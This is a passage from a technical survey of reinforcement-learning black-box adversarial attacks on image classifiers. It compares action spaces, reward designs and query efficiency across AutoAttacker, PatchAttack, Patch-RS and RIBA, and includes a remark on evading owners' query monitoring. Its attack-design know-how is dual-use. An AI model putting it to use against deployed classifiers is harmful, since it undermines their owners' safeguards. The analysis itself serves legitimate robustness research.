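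The rule also makes it easier to assign credit to each action, because an action cannot undo earlier progress and its gain appears immediately as its reward. The agent needs to estimate future rewards only to judge whether a change will make later gains easier or harder. With γ = 0, it would ignore those later effects and become a contextual bandit whose context is the current altered image.

But the rule discards information, since a proposal that raised the confidence slightly and one that raised it a lot both earn zero. It also requires a random policy, because a rejection leaves the state unchanged and a deterministic policy would repeat the rejected proposal until its steps ran out.

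The rule also prevents the agent from accepting a change that raises the confidence now but makes a larger fall possible later. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues had given the ability to handle delayed rewards as one reason for using reinforcement learning, and a keep-if-better attack loses most of that advantage.

### When a sequence is worth having

When the classifier returns scores and the attack may change every pixel, a sequence of steps has little advantage over a single decision. The scores depend only on the image the classifier receives, not on the steps that produced it. Apart from clipping, a hundred small changes are equivalent to their sum, which a one-step agent could propose directly. Intermediate queries provide information, but a one-step agent also learns from its earlier proposals by updating its policy.

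A trained policy with fixed weights can benefit more from a sequence of steps. If a policy that makes a single decision fails, it can only draw another perturbation from the same distribution. A sequential policy receives the classifier's latest outputs as part of its state, so it can adjust its next perturbation on a new image without further training.

Sequences also suit attacks that are allowed to change only a few pixels, if the effects of those pixels interact. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels and about 9.3 trillion possible sets of five. A sequential agent makes five choices from about a thousand options each, and can base each choice on the previous ones. This works best if the early choices earn some reward of their own. If two pixels lower the confidence only in combination, an agent that keeps only changes that lower it will discard the first pixel before trying the second.

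The case for a sequence is also strong when the classifier returns only a label. Most small perturbations of the original image leave the label unchanged, so a one-step agent would keep getting the same reward. The label-only attack of Ilyas and colleagues instead starts from an image of the target class and moves towards the original in stages, keeping the target label. Each stage depends on the image that the previous one reached. However, *Agentic ESOpt* (2026), which concerns language-model agents, notes that returns can become sparser or less informative as the horizon grows, and that this can make even evolution strategies harder to optimise.

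*MAB-Malware* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2020) argues that a bandit suits attacks on malware classifiers better than a full decision process, because the available changes are mostly independent and one or two are usually enough. Its bandit evaded two machine-learning detectors on 97.72% and 74.4% of samples and clearly beat random selection from the same changes. The gain does not come from the bandit form alone, because the method also reused successful content and rewarded only the necessary changes.

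AutoAttacker could change every pixel at each step and received all ten probabilities after each query, so taking several steps added little beyond the chance to adjust to the classifier's outputs on each new image. It is unknown how much using a sequence lowered its success rate. Krone and colleagues' one-step attack had a far higher success rate, but the two attacks also differ in datasets, goals, budgets and algorithms. Running AutoAttacker's agent with one-step episodes, and everything else unchanged, would measure the effect of the sequence.

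## The actions: pixels, regions, patches and compressed codes

AutoAttacker's agent had to choose 784 numbers at every step. Agents in other reinforcement learning attacks choose far fewer, such as the coordinates of a few rectangles' corners, or a short code that another network expands into an image. An agent with fewer numbers to choose can learn more quickly which ones matter, but the restriction prevents it from producing some adversarial images.

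### What each extra value costs

Suppose that near the original image the reward is linear, so a small perturbation δ changes it by g·δ, where g is the gradient. The attacker draws n noise images ξ₁, …, ξₙ, each with d independent entries from a standard normal distribution, and measures how much each one changes the reward. Averaging the noise images with those changes as weights, much as NES does, gives an estimate of the gradient:

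ĝ = [(g·ξ₁)ξ₁ + … + (g·ξₙ)ξₙ] / n

The cosine between ĝ and g measures how good the estimate is. To calculate it, take g to have length 1. Then ĝ·g averages 1, because each (g·ξᵢ)² does. The squared length of ĝ is a sum of n² products between terms, divided by n². The n(n − 1) products of two different terms average 1 each. The n products of a term with itself average d + 2, because the part of ξ along g contributes 3 (the average fourth power of a standard normal variable) and the other d − 1 directions contribute 1 each. The expected squared length is therefore

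[n(n − 1) + n(d + 2)] / n² = (n + d + 1) / n

Dividing the square of the average ĝ·g by this length gives

cos² ≈ n / (n + d + 1)

With 100 samples, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is about 0.94 for 12 values, 0.34 for AutoAttacker's 784, 0.18 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image and 0.02 for the 268,203 of Inception-v3. A step of fixed length raises a linear reward in proportion to this cosine, so a step with 12 values gains about five times as much as one with 3,072 if the gradients are equally steep. Keeping the cosine at 0.94 would take about 6,000 samples for 784 values and 24,000 for 3,072.

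Published results agree. A theorem in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) implies almost the same squared cosine, n/(n + d − 1), when every noise image has length 1. *AutoZOOM* (2018) cites convergence rates of √(d/T) after T iterations for attacks that estimate gradients from queries, so the number of iterations needed also grows in proportion to d.

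Prior knowledge becomes more useful as d grows. Cheng and colleagues considered an attacker who can combine random samples with a guess at the gradient from a substitute network, and calculated when the attacker should use the guess alone. If the alternative is 100 samples, the guess needs a cosine with the true gradient of at least 0.97 when d is 12 and 0.45 when d is 784. For a large image with d of 268,203, it needs only 0.03, which is barely better than a random guess.

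### PatchAttack

*PatchAttack* (Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2020) uses an agent to place three rectangles on ImageNet images. This takes twelve numbers, since two opposite corners define each rectangle. The attack covers parts of the image with visible patches and leaves the rest unchanged.

The policy is a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which produces a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory of the earlier items. It chooses the twelve coordinates in turn, each time computing a probability for every option and drawing one. Once it has chosen all twelve, the attack fills the rectangles with grey and queries the classifier once. The twelve choices share a single reward:

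untargeted: r = ln(1 − p_y) − A/σ²

targeted: r = ln p_t − A/σ²

Here p_y is the probability of the correct class, p_t is the probability of the target class, A is the area the rectangles cover, and σ sets how heavily the reward penalises area. In an untargeted attack, lowering p_y from 0.9 to 0.5 raises the first term from −2.30 to −0.69. The agent learns by the basic policy gradient, with a baseline subtracted from the reward. In a second version, the agent also chooses each rectangle's colour, for a total of 21 choices.

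The solid rectangles worked well in untargeted attacks but poorly in targeted ones. Yang and colleagues explain that a solid patch can hide what is in the image but adds almost nothing that resembles another class. They therefore built a dictionary of 30 textures for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes:

1. Run training images of a class through VGG-19, a standard image network, and record which of its feature detectors respond together. These patterns describe texture without regard to position.
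2. Mask the parts of each image that matter little to VGG-19's classification, so that the texture comes from the object and not the background.
3. Group the resulting descriptions into 30 clusters per class.
4. For each cluster, start from random noise and adjust an image until its texture matches.

With the dictionary, each patch is a square of fixed size, and the agent makes five choices: two for the patch's position in the image, one for the texture, and two for where in the texture to cut it out. The agent trains on one patch until its reward levels off. If the classifier still classifies the image correctly, the patch stays in place and a new agent adds another, up to a maximum number. PatchAttack searches each image separately, training new agents each time.

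Yang and colleagues attacked four networks on 1,000 images. Their untargeted attacks could use up to 10,000 queries and eight textured patches, each covering 2% of the image. These attacks reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 72.8% to 0.3%, a success rate of 99.6% on the images it had originally classified correctly. On average, they took 983 queries and covered 3.1% of the image. The success rate was above 99% on the other three networks too. Targeted attacks, which could use up to 50,000 queries and ten patches of 4% each, succeeded on at least 99.7% of images for every network.

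### Where PatchAttack's success came from

PatchAttack differs from AutoAttacker in its learning algorithm, its small number of choices, its visible patches and its dictionary of prior knowledge. Yang and colleagues separated some of these factors by letting a random sampling method, which draws patches without training a policy, search the same spaces as the agent. The results below are for targeted attacks on ResNet-50.

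| Patches | Search | Success rate | Area covered | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured rectangles | Random sampling | 24.8% | 69.6% | 50,000 |
| Coloured rectangles | Reinforcement learning | 25.9% | 18.5% | 28,361 |
| Textured squares | Random sampling | 99.8% | 10.9% | 14,345 |
| Textured squares | Reinforcement learning | 99.7% | 10.0% | 8,643 |

Success depended far more on the dictionary than on the search method. Switching from solid colours to textures raised the success rate by about 75 percentage points with either search method. Replacing random sampling with reinforcement learning changed it by about one point at most, though learning did help the agent cover less of the image with coloured rectangles, because its reward penalised area.

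The agent also used 40% fewer queries with textures, but some of that difference probably comes from when each method stopped. The sampler's average of 14,345 queries matches exactly if the 1,000 images took 2,869 patches in all and every patch used 5,000 queries, a tenth of the limit. Its untargeted average of 3,522.5 also fits a quota of 2,500 queries per patch. The sampler therefore seems to have used its full quota on every patch, while the agent stopped once its reward levelled off. A sampler with a similar stopping rule might have come closer to the agent's query count.

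The texture dictionary also transfers between networks. For comparison, Yang and colleagues built a second dictionary by optimising patches against VGG-19 with full access to its weights. Those patches produced the target class on 98.2% of images for VGG-19, but on no more than 1.7% for any of the four other networks. The textures also came from VGG-19, yet they worked on all four. They capture something general about how image networks recognise the classes, and the attacker learns this without querying the target network.

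In untargeted attacks, random sampling worked well even without textures. Three grey rectangles placed at random reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 0.4%, but they covered 18% of the image on average, compared with 6.6% for the agent's rectangles. A search over the twelve numbers that define three rectangles can therefore succeed almost every time without learning, if it is allowed to cover that much of the image.

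That freedom is the hardest part of PatchAttack to compare with other attacks. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021), a survey of 20 black-box attacks, puts PatchAttack in a "non-traditional" group because it has no limit on the L2 or L∞ norm. On an image 224 pixels wide, a patch covering 4% contains about 6,000 values. If each changes by a typical 0.3, the perturbation has an L2 norm of about 23, more than four times the limit of 5 in *Square Attack*.

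Defences against small changes may also fail against patches. Yang and colleagues attacked a network built and trained to resist small perturbations. A 100-step white-box attack that made small changes across the image reduced its accuracy only from 61.6% to 45.5%. Textured patches reduced it to 1.6% or less, with fewer than 1,000 queries on average. None of these experiments combines a small action space for the agent with a small perturbation budget, so they cannot show how much fewer choices would have helped AutoAttacker.

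### A random search on the same task

Yang and colleagues argued that learning finds patches with far fewer queries than random search does, but the random search they tested was fairly weak. A stronger one, Patch-RS, soon beat their method, PatchAttack. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) introduced Patch-RS in *Sparse-RS*, adapting the ideas of Square Attack to patches. It starts with a patch of randomly placed squares in extreme colours. At each step it either moves the patch or recolours a square inside it, and keeps the change only if the classifier's loss improves. Both the moves and the squares shrink as the search goes on.

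Croce and colleagues ran both attacks on 500 ImageNet images, with one patch per image. Untargeted attacks had a 20 × 20 pixel patch and a budget of 10,000 queries, while targeted attacks had a 40 × 40 pixel patch and 50,000 queries. They also tested a method that estimates gradients for the patch's pixels, and a white-box attack for reference.

| Attack | VGG, untargeted | ResNet, untargeted | VGG, targeted | ResNet, targeted |
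|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchAttack | 46.1% | 49.0% | 5.1% | 6.0% |
| Estimated gradients | 55.1% | 40.6% | 23.9% | 18.4% |
| Patch-RS | 87.8% | 79.5% | 72.7% | 55.6% |
| White-box | 98.3% | 82.2% | 99.4% | 94.8% |

Patch-RS performed much better in every case. It also used fewer queries, averaging 2,160 in untargeted attacks on VGG, compared with 6,085 for PatchAttack. Both averages include failed attacks.

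PatchAttack's five choices per patch appear to have been too few here. A 20 × 20 patch contains 1,200 colour values, and Patch-RS can set any of them, while PatchAttack can only cut a piece from a ready-made texture. Those pieces are unlikely to include a patch that exploits a weakness of one particular network. Several larger patches can succeed through a general resemblance to another class, but a small patch has to be more precise. More freedom does not guarantee success, however, since the gradient-estimation attack could also set all 1,200 values and did worse than PatchAttack on ResNet in the untargeted test. Patch-RS also benefits from well-designed proposals.

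The test does not show which method is better when several patches are allowed. A 20 × 20 patch covers 0.8% of the image, whereas PatchAttack's original experiments allowed patches to cover up to 16% in untargeted attacks. Under those conditions, both searches might succeed almost every time, so they could be compared only by the number of queries they use.

### A few pixels at a time

An agent can also keep its action small by changing only a few values per step and letting the changes accumulate. Domico and colleagues limited each action to five values because they expected that learning to change every value would be too difficult. Over 300 steps, such an agent can alter at most 1,500 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values. A short attack therefore cannot make a small change to every value, which is the kind of change an L∞ budget favours.

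Croce and colleagues studied a stricter version, in which the attack can change only k pixels but can give them any colour. Their random search starts with k random pixels in extreme colours, swaps some of them for others at each step, and keeps the swap if the loss improves. With a limit of 150 of an image's 50,176 pixels, the search fooled a VGG network on every image the network had classified correctly, using a median of 25 queries. With a limit of 50 pixels, the network misclassified 98.2% of images, compared with 87.0% under the best white-box attack. Gradient methods handle this limit badly because choosing which pixels to change is a discrete problem.

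They also calculated how long such a search should take on a simple linear classifier with d inputs that are each 0 or 1. Finding the k best inputs to flip would normally mean measuring all d. The search needs far fewer queries if it can settle for any k of the best m. When it swaps one input at a time, the expected number of queries is below

(d − k) · k · (ln k + 2) / (m − k)

For d = 150,528, k = 50 and m = 5,000, this is about 9,000 queries, or 6% of the number needed to measure every input. It takes fewer queries because any 50 of the best 5,000 inputs are accepted. These are often enough, since an attack needs only one adversarial image, which doesn't have to be the most damaging.

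### Searching in a compressed code

Another way to shrink the action is to use an autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers called a latent code. Its second half, the decoder, rebuilds the image from the code. In *Black-box attacks on image classification model with advantage actor-critic algorithm*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to add a perturbation to the code, instead of the pixels, at each step. The decoder then turns the altered code into an image. They report finding adversarial images for most ImageNet samples in a limited number of steps.

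The decoder determines which adversarial images the agent can reach. A code with 500 numbers can describe at most a 500-dimensional family of images. A decoder trained on photographs will mostly produce images that resemble photographs, often slightly blurred. It is unlikely to produce the sharp stripes and saturated squares that make Square Attack efficient, but it may produce changes in shape or lighting that a pixel-by-pixel search would take a long time to find.

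Compression also makes it harder to stay within the perturbation budget, because a decoder rarely rebuilds an image exactly. If one pixel comes back 0.1 too bright, the image exceeds an L∞ budget of 0.05 before the agent changes anything. The attacker can avoid this by decoding only the perturbation, adding it to the original image and clipping the result.

An attack can search compressed codes without reinforcement learning. Krone and colleagues describe an earlier attack that adds random perturbations to an image's code and tests the decoded results. They also criticise existing reinforcement learning attacks, including one by Kang and colleagues, for using general-purpose algorithms that ignore the problem's specific features. An autoencoder adds knowledge about images, but the agent still has to discover how to attack the classifier.

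### Enlarging a coarse perturbation

A simpler form of compression is to choose a small perturbation and stretch it over the whole image. On ImageNet, Krone and colleagues had their agent choose a perturbation of 32 × 32 pixels, then enlarged it to the classifier's input size. For Inception-v3, this reduces the action from 268,203 values to 3,072. They did this to reduce computation, but it can also reduce the number of queries.

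Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *QEBA*, worked out when it does. Let ρ be the length of the part of the gradient that lies among the coarse perturbations, divided by the gradient's full length. If the coarse perturbations have k dimensions, and the attacker tests n perpendicular directions among them, the expected cosine with the true gradient is

cos ≈ c · ρ · √(n/k)

where c is a constant between 0.64 and 1. The constant appears because their attack sees only labels and learns one bit from each query. For a search over all d values, ρ is 1 and k is d, so a reduction improves the estimate only if ρ is greater than √(k/d). A randomly chosen set of perturbations has a ρ of about √(k/d) and gains nothing.

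Coarse perturbations do better than random ones because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients. Li and colleagues found that a well-chosen set of perturbations with a sixteenth of the dimensions could reach a ρ of 0.5, twice the break-even value of 0.25, so the cosine should double. By their figures, it rose from about 0.02 to about 0.06 with 100 queries, somewhat more than their formula implies. They tried enlarging small perturbations, using low-frequency cosine waves, and using the directions in which another network's gradients varied most. The last option can retain fine detail, but it needs access to that network.

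Enlarging the perturbation rules out patterns finer than the coarse grid. When 32 pixels are stretched to 299, each covers a block about nine pixels wide, and the perturbation can change only gradually within that block, so it cannot contain one-pixel stripes like those Square Attack starts with. On Inception-v3, Krone and colleagues got better results by repeating the 32 × 32 perturbation to fill 64 × 64 pixels before enlarging it. This allows detail about half as wide, but each quarter of the image receives the same pattern, so the agent can no longer treat the left and right sides differently.

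### Success with 3,072 values

The cosine calculation suggests that having to choose 784 values slowed AutoAttacker down, but later work shows that an agent can handle more. The agent of Krone and colleagues chooses 3,072 values at once and succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image. It needed a median of only 50 queries, with a perturbation budget of 0.031, about a tenth of AutoAttacker's smaller budget. With 50 random samples, the expected cosine in 3,072 dimensions is only 0.13.

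Such a poor estimate can be enough because an L∞ budget limits each value separately. Suppose the attacker moves every value by ε in the direction given by the sign of the estimate. The L2 length of the perturbation is then ε√d, which grows with the number of values, while the cosine falls at about the same rate. If n is much smaller than d and no few values dominate the gradient, the two effects cancel, and the reward rises by about

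0.8 · ε · √n · ‖g‖

This formula does not include the number of values. As that number increases, the attacker achieves a smaller share of the maximum gain, but the maximum itself grows. Under an L2 budget, the maximum does not grow to offset the smaller share, because the budget limits the total length of the perturbation regardless of the number of values.

The results of Krone and colleagues' attack show that a large action space does not prevent success. But their attack had an easier goal than AutoAttacker's targeted runs and could make up to 10,000 queries per image, a hundred times as many, so using 784 values may still have lowered AutoAttacker's success rate.

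The formula also assumes that the n samples are independent. If AutoAttacker's fading noise made most of its 100 proposals for an image nearly identical, they gave the agent little more information than a single proposal would have, and the agent would have learned slowly even if it had far fewer values to choose.

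## The reward: what the agent is paid for

An agent also learns slowly if its proposals differ but all earn nearly the same reward. The reward therefore has to be higher for better failed proposals than for worse ones, long before any proposal succeeds.

### A reward for success alone

The simplest reward is 1 for an adversarial image and 0 for anything else. Every proposal before the first success gets 0, so the agent has no basis for preferring one to another. This reward is useless in a per-image search, because the search stops at the first success, before the agent can learn from it.

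A policy trained on many images can learn from such a reward if it succeeds often enough. In *Noise as a Double-Edged Sword*, Bakos, Madani and Davoudi (2024) trained an agent to fool classifiers of German traffic signs by changing up to 32 pixels, one at a time. The agent lost 1 point for each change, gained 10 for success, and lost another 10 if it failed after 32 changes. A failed episode therefore always totalled −42, however close it came to fooling the classifier, while a success after n changes totalled 10 − n. Over all of training, the agent fooled three classifiers in roughly 73% to 83% of episodes, and successful attacks took 6.5 to 9.1 changes on average. The agent could set a pixel to any of eight intensities, without a tight limit on the size of the change, so early successes were probably common. Under a tight limit they would be rarer, and the agent could need many more queries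 before its first useful reward.

### Class scores and logarithms

With class scores, an attacker can measure how close each failed attempt came to changing the label. One natural measure is the margin, the probability of the most likely wrong class minus that of the correct class. It is negative while the classifier is right and becomes positive when the label changes.

The margin barely moves when the classifier is very confident. Suppose a change to the image lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.9999 to 0.9990 and raises that of a single rival from 0.0001 to 0.0010. The rival is now ten times as probable, but the margin rises by only 0.0018. If the margin is instead the difference between the natural logarithms of the two probabilities, it rises by about 2.3. The table compares four possible rewards for this change. Its last column gives the fraction of the distance to equal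 probabilities (0.5 each) that the change covers.

| Reward | Before | After | Share of the way to a flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain margin: p(rival) − p(correct) | −0.9998 | −0.9980 | 0.18% |
| Log margin: ln p(rival) − ln p(correct) | −9.21 | −6.91 | 25% |
| −ln p(correct) | 0.0001 | 0.0010 | 0.13% |
| ln(1 − p(correct)) | −9.21 | −6.91 | 27% |

The log margin works well because of how networks compute probabilities. A network first produces an unrestricted score z for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits with the softmax function:

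pₖ = exp(zₖ) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

All K classes share the same denominator, so it cancels when one log probability is subtracted from another:

ln pᵢ − ln pⱼ = zᵢ − zⱼ

The log margin is therefore the gap between two logits, which the white-box C&W attack takes directly from the network. Chen and colleagues based their black-box loss on the C&W loss. With two classes, a small change in the logit gap changes the plain margin by 2p(1 − p) times as much, where p is the probability of either class. This factor is 0.5 when the classes are equally likely and 0.0002 when the correct class has probability 0.9999, so the plain margin is 2,500 times less sensitive at the start of this attack than at the end.

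Krone and colleagues use the log margin as their reward and tested its effect on 200 CIFAR-10 images with three random seeds. Adding the logarithm raised their attack's success rate from 99% to 100% and cut the average number of queries from 579 to 107. They kept the other settings they had tuned for the full attack, so the plain margin might do somewhat better with settings tuned for it, particularly because their agent is also trained to keep its proposals varied, and that aim has more influence when the rewards are small.

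The logarithm stretches differences between probabilities near 0 and leaves those near 1 almost unchanged, so it helps here only when applied to the rival's probability or to 1 − p(correct). PatchAttack's untargeted reward uses the latter. Domico and colleagues reward the drop in ln p(correct), the third reward in the table, which is even less sensitive here than the plain margin.

A reward based only on the correct class can also rank images in the wrong order. On a ten-class problem, an image with probability 0.45 on the correct class and 0.55 on one rival is adversarial. An image with 0.12 on the correct class and about 0.098 on each of the nine rivals is still classified correctly, but it gets the larger reward because its correct-class probability is lower. The log margin ranks every adversarial image above every failure.

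A reward that uses logarithms can fail if the service rounds its probabilities. At three decimals, a rival class at 0.0001 appears as 0, whose logarithm is minus infinity, so the attacker has to substitute some small number. A reward formula can also exaggerate small changes. *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues, 2025) uses a score that includes −1/log(1/p) for the correct class. With natural logarithms, a fall from 0.9999 to 0.9990 raises that term by 9,000, while a fall from 0.6 to 0.5 raises it by 0.5. If the formula is used as printed, nearly all the reward for attacking a confident classifier would come from the first slight drop. The agent in this paper depends less on its reward than most, because a separate test of each patch's effect determines where the changes go and the agent chooses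 only how many to make.

A graded reward also has to lead towards the goal. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents to cross a small grid to a goal through the one gap in a line of lava. Agents learned faster with a bonus based on the shortest open path than with a reward only at the goal. A bonus based on straight-line distance, which ignores the lava, gave no detectable benefit. Class scores could similarly mislead an attacker if the changes that raise a rival class's score fastest at first lead to an image that no further small change improves.

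### AutoAttacker's reward

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues tried several combinations of terms and found this one the most robust:

R = r₁ + r₄ − r₆/r₅

Here r₁ is w₁ times the target digit's score F_T, and r₄ is w₄ times the target's lead over the highest other score, or zero if it does not lead. The size of the action enters through r₅ = w₅‖a‖₂, and r₆ = −c, where c is a positive constant. Written out, the reward is

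R = w₁F_T + w₄ · max(0, F_T − F_other) + c / (w₅‖a‖₂)

They did not publish the weights or c, so the following is an inference from the printed formula, and it assumes positive weights.

The first term rewards the target's current score at every step, whether or not it has improved. Suppose both weights are 1, the scores are probabilities, and the agent holds the target at 0.45 while another digit stays ahead. The agent then earns 0.45 per step. Over 100 steps at γ = 0.9, the discounted total is about 10 times the reward per step, or 4.5. Succeeding on the first step ends the episode and earns at most 2 from the first two terms, even if the target's probability reaches 1. The agent therefore earns more by keeping the target just short of success.

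The third term makes inaction even more attractive. If c and w₅ are both 1, an action that changes all 784 pixels by 0.3 has a length of 8.4 and earns a bonus of 0.12. The bonus rises to 10 for an action of length 0.1 and to 100 for one of length 0.01. It has no upper limit, so whatever the weights, a small enough action earns more than finishing.

AutoAttacker's actor learns from the slope of the critic's predictions, and an accurate critic would reproduce the slope of this bonus. That slope points towards smaller actions and has size c/(w₅‖a‖²), so it becomes 100 times as steep when the action shrinks to a tenth of its length. The exploration noise would limit the steepness early in an episode because it is part of the action, but it fades in proportion to 1/t. If the actor itself proposed no change, the bonus would tend to grow in proportion to t.

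This fits the runaway predictions that Tsingenopoulos and colleagues reported when they combined a high discount factor with r₅. Over 100 steps, a constant bonus adds up to about 10 times its size at γ = 0.9 and about 63 times at γ = 0.99, so raising γ makes the return from standing still much larger. The printed algorithm also makes no exception for the last step of an episode. If the code followed it exactly, the critic kept adding predicted rewards after a success, and a constant bonus at γ = 0.99 would build up to 100 times its size. The agent would then not learn that success ends its rewards, which would give it less reason to stop short of success but make the runaway values worse.

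The instability may have other causes, since a critic that learns from its own estimates can diverge even when every reward is zero. The weights may also have kept the bonus small for ordinary actions, and the reward worked better than the alternatives Tsingenopoulos and colleagues tried. They call r₅ a penalty, which fits positive weights, because a larger action then gets a smaller bonus. If w₅ were negative, the term would instead penalize small actions, also without limit.

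Rewarding tiny actions could also help explain why the agent stalled. An actor whose actions were pushed towards zero would keep proposing similar changes even if the noise was adequate. Recording the lengths of the actor's proposals, or doing a run without the third term, would show whether the reward or the noise caused the stall.

### Paying for improvement

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues listed the increase in the target's score since the previous step as a possible reward term. This term avoids rewarding the agent for hovering, but they left it out of their final formula. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* draws the same distinction, between rewarding a score's current value and rewarding its improvement, for reinforcement learning in general.

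Let Φₜ be the score of the image after t steps, for example its log margin. If the reward for each step is Φₜ₊₁ − Φₜ, a step that leaves the score unchanged gets zero reward. The intermediate scores cancel, as in the earlier cat example, so the undiscounted total over T steps is Φ_T − Φ₀.

With discounting, the same rewards add up to

G = γᵀ⁻¹Φ_T − Φ₀ + (1 − γ)[Φ₁ + γΦ₂ + … + γᵀ⁻²Φ_{T−1}]

Raising any of the intermediate scores in the bracket raises the return, so the agent benefits from improving the image early. The size of this incentive depends on γ. Domico and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so a wasted query reduces the value of all later gains by 1%. A gain on the 300th step counts for about 5% of its size, and their successful attacks often took around 300 queries, so late progress added little to the return. Bakos and colleagues instead subtract a fixed 1 point per change, however little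 remains to gain.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) give a closely related formula in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They wanted bonuses that speed up learning without changing which policy is best, and showed that some well-known failures came from bonuses of other forms. Their bonus is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where s is the old state and s′ the new one. Its discounted total over an episode is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) sets out. If Φ is zero in every final state, all completed episodes from the same start receive the same total bonus, whatever their length. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that no policy can then raise its return by looping.

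Such a bonus needs a separate reward for success, because on its own it gives the agent no reason to prefer one completed attack to another. Domico and colleagues' attack has no such reward, so it relies on the plain difference, without the extra γ, to favour speed.

The bonus of Ng and colleagues can still distort the reward for individual steps. A log margin Φ is negative until the label flips, so leaving the image unchanged earns a positive bonus of (γ − 1)Φ. At γ = 0.99 and a log margin of −9.21, this is 0.09 per step. The total over a completed episode is unaffected, but a learning algorithm that judges actions by only the next few rewards may be misled. Khabibullaev and Dandekar found that some of their agents got stuck in loops with a bonus of this form. The loops persisted when they shifted Φ to make the bonus for an unchanged image negative, so the loops must have had at least one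 other cause.

Rewarding gains while ignoring losses is far more dangerous. In an attack, an agent could lower the probability of the correct class from 0.90 to 0.80, undo the change and repeat. At a reward of ln(0.90/0.80) = 0.12 per cycle, 50 cycles would earn 5.9, while lowering the probability once from 0.90 to 0.45 earns 0.69. In 20 runs, Khabibullaev and Dandekar gave their agents a bonus only for gains, and none of the agents learned the task. Domico and colleagues' agent never receives a negative reward in the fixed-budget version, but it cannot exploit this loop because the environment rejects any change that would undo a gain.

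### A limit on distortion or a price for it

An attack also has to keep the perturbation small. Domico and colleagues compared two ways of doing this with the same agent. Their Max Loss version enforces an L2 budget ε by projection. If a proposed perturbation δ is longer than ε, the environment shrinks it to fit:

δ ← δ · ε / ‖δ‖₂

The reward contains no term for distortion.

With their budget of 0.3, projection soon takes effect. An action that changes five values by 0.05 each has a length of 0.05√5 = 0.112, and seven such actions on different values have a combined length of 0.112√7 = 0.296, which almost uses up the budget. After that, each accepted change slightly shrinks all the earlier ones. The environment does this shrinking, and the agent only has to find changes that help more than the shrinking hurts.

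The Min Norm version has no budget. It accepts a proposed perturbation δ′ in place of the current δ if

c(‖δ‖₂ − ‖δ′‖₂) + (ln p − ln p′) > 0

where p and p′ are the probabilities of the correct class before and after, and c is the price of distortion. The reward combines the same two differences, but Domico and colleagues attach c to different terms in different places. In the acceptance rule and in their discussion of the experiments, it multiplies the change in distortion. In their main formula for the reward, it multiplies the change in confidence.

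The difference is large because Domico and colleagues set c to 0.01 on CIFAR-10. Suppose the agent's first action has a length of 0.112 and lowers the confidence in the correct class from 0.90 to 0.45. If c applies to distortion, the reward is 0.693 − 0.001 = 0.692. If c applies to confidence, the reward is 0.007 − 0.112 = −0.105, and the agent would get a higher reward by leaving the image unchanged. When they raised c, the success rate and the distortion both fell, which suggests that c applied to distortion in practice.

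They concluded that the agent has difficulty reducing both distortion and queries when only the reward discourages distortion. Training reduced Max Loss's queries per success by up to 16.9%, whereas Min Norm improved only against VGG-16 networks, by 6.6% on average. Min Norm's average distortion ranged from about 0.11 to 0.42, depending on the dataset and classifier. Min Norm still used fewer queries per success than Max Loss throughout.

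The distortion penalty may explain part of the difficulty, because it can block the start of an attack. At c = 0.01, a full-sized first action incurs a penalty of 0.0011. If it lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.9999 to 0.9990, it gains only 0.0009, so the environment would reject it. Later actions add less: once the perturbation has a length of 0.3, a full-sized change to five new values adds only 0.02 to the length and 0.0002 to the penalty. The added penalty is therefore largest when this reward is least sensitive. The total penalty at length 0.3 is only 0.003, which is negligible beside the 0.693 gained by halving the classifier's confidence. A higher c would restrain distortion better but block more first steps. With the log margin, the same first action would gain 2.3 and pass easily.

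Sarkar and colleagues define the reward as the gain in the classification score divided by the L2 distance added. This favours efficient changes, but also slow attacks. One step that gains 1 and adds a distance of 1 receives a reward of 1. Ten steps in the same direction that each gain 0.1 and add 0.1 also receive a reward of 1 each, for a total of 10, or about 8 with their discount factor of 0.95. The division also becomes unstable when a step adds almost no distance, though this is less likely because their agent always adds distortion to more patches than it removes it from. After the attack succeeds, a separate clean-up stage removes unnecessary distortion.

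Under an L∞ budget, the reward needs no penalty for distortion. Krone and colleagues pass each of the agent's numbers through the function tanh, which lies between −1 and 1, and multiply by ε, so every proposal fits the budget. For an L2 budget, they suggest adding a penalty, because tanh limits each value separately. The projection in Max Loss could be used instead, since it can shrink a whole perturbation before the query.

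AutoAttacker seems to have both limited distortion and rewarded the agent for small actions. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues describe the search as a path inside a box that caps the change to each pixel, so the agent did not need that reward to stay within the limit. The reward depended on the length of the latest action rather than the accumulated distortion, and a hundred small steps can take an image as far from the original as one large one.

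## Learning more from each query: stored experience, critics and exploration

A well-designed reward makes each of the classifier's answers more informative, but every answer still requires a query. Krone and colleagues' RIBA ("reinforcement learning inspired black-box adversarial attack") saves queries by learning from each answer many times. After each query it updates its critic 40 times and its policy 120 times, whereas AutoAttacker updated each network once.

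### Paying with computation

A classifier's owner can charge for queries, limit their rate and look for suspicious runs of similar images. Updating a small network on the attacker's own machine takes very little computation, and the classifier's owner cannot see the updates.

Only some algorithms allow this trade. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, attribute much of reinforcement learning's need for data to on-policy learning, because it requires new samples for nearly every update. A RIBA attack that succeeds after 50 queries has updated its policy about 5,300 times. An on-policy agent would need at least one query per update, or about 5,300 in total, whereas an off-policy agent can reuse the 50 results in its replay buffer.

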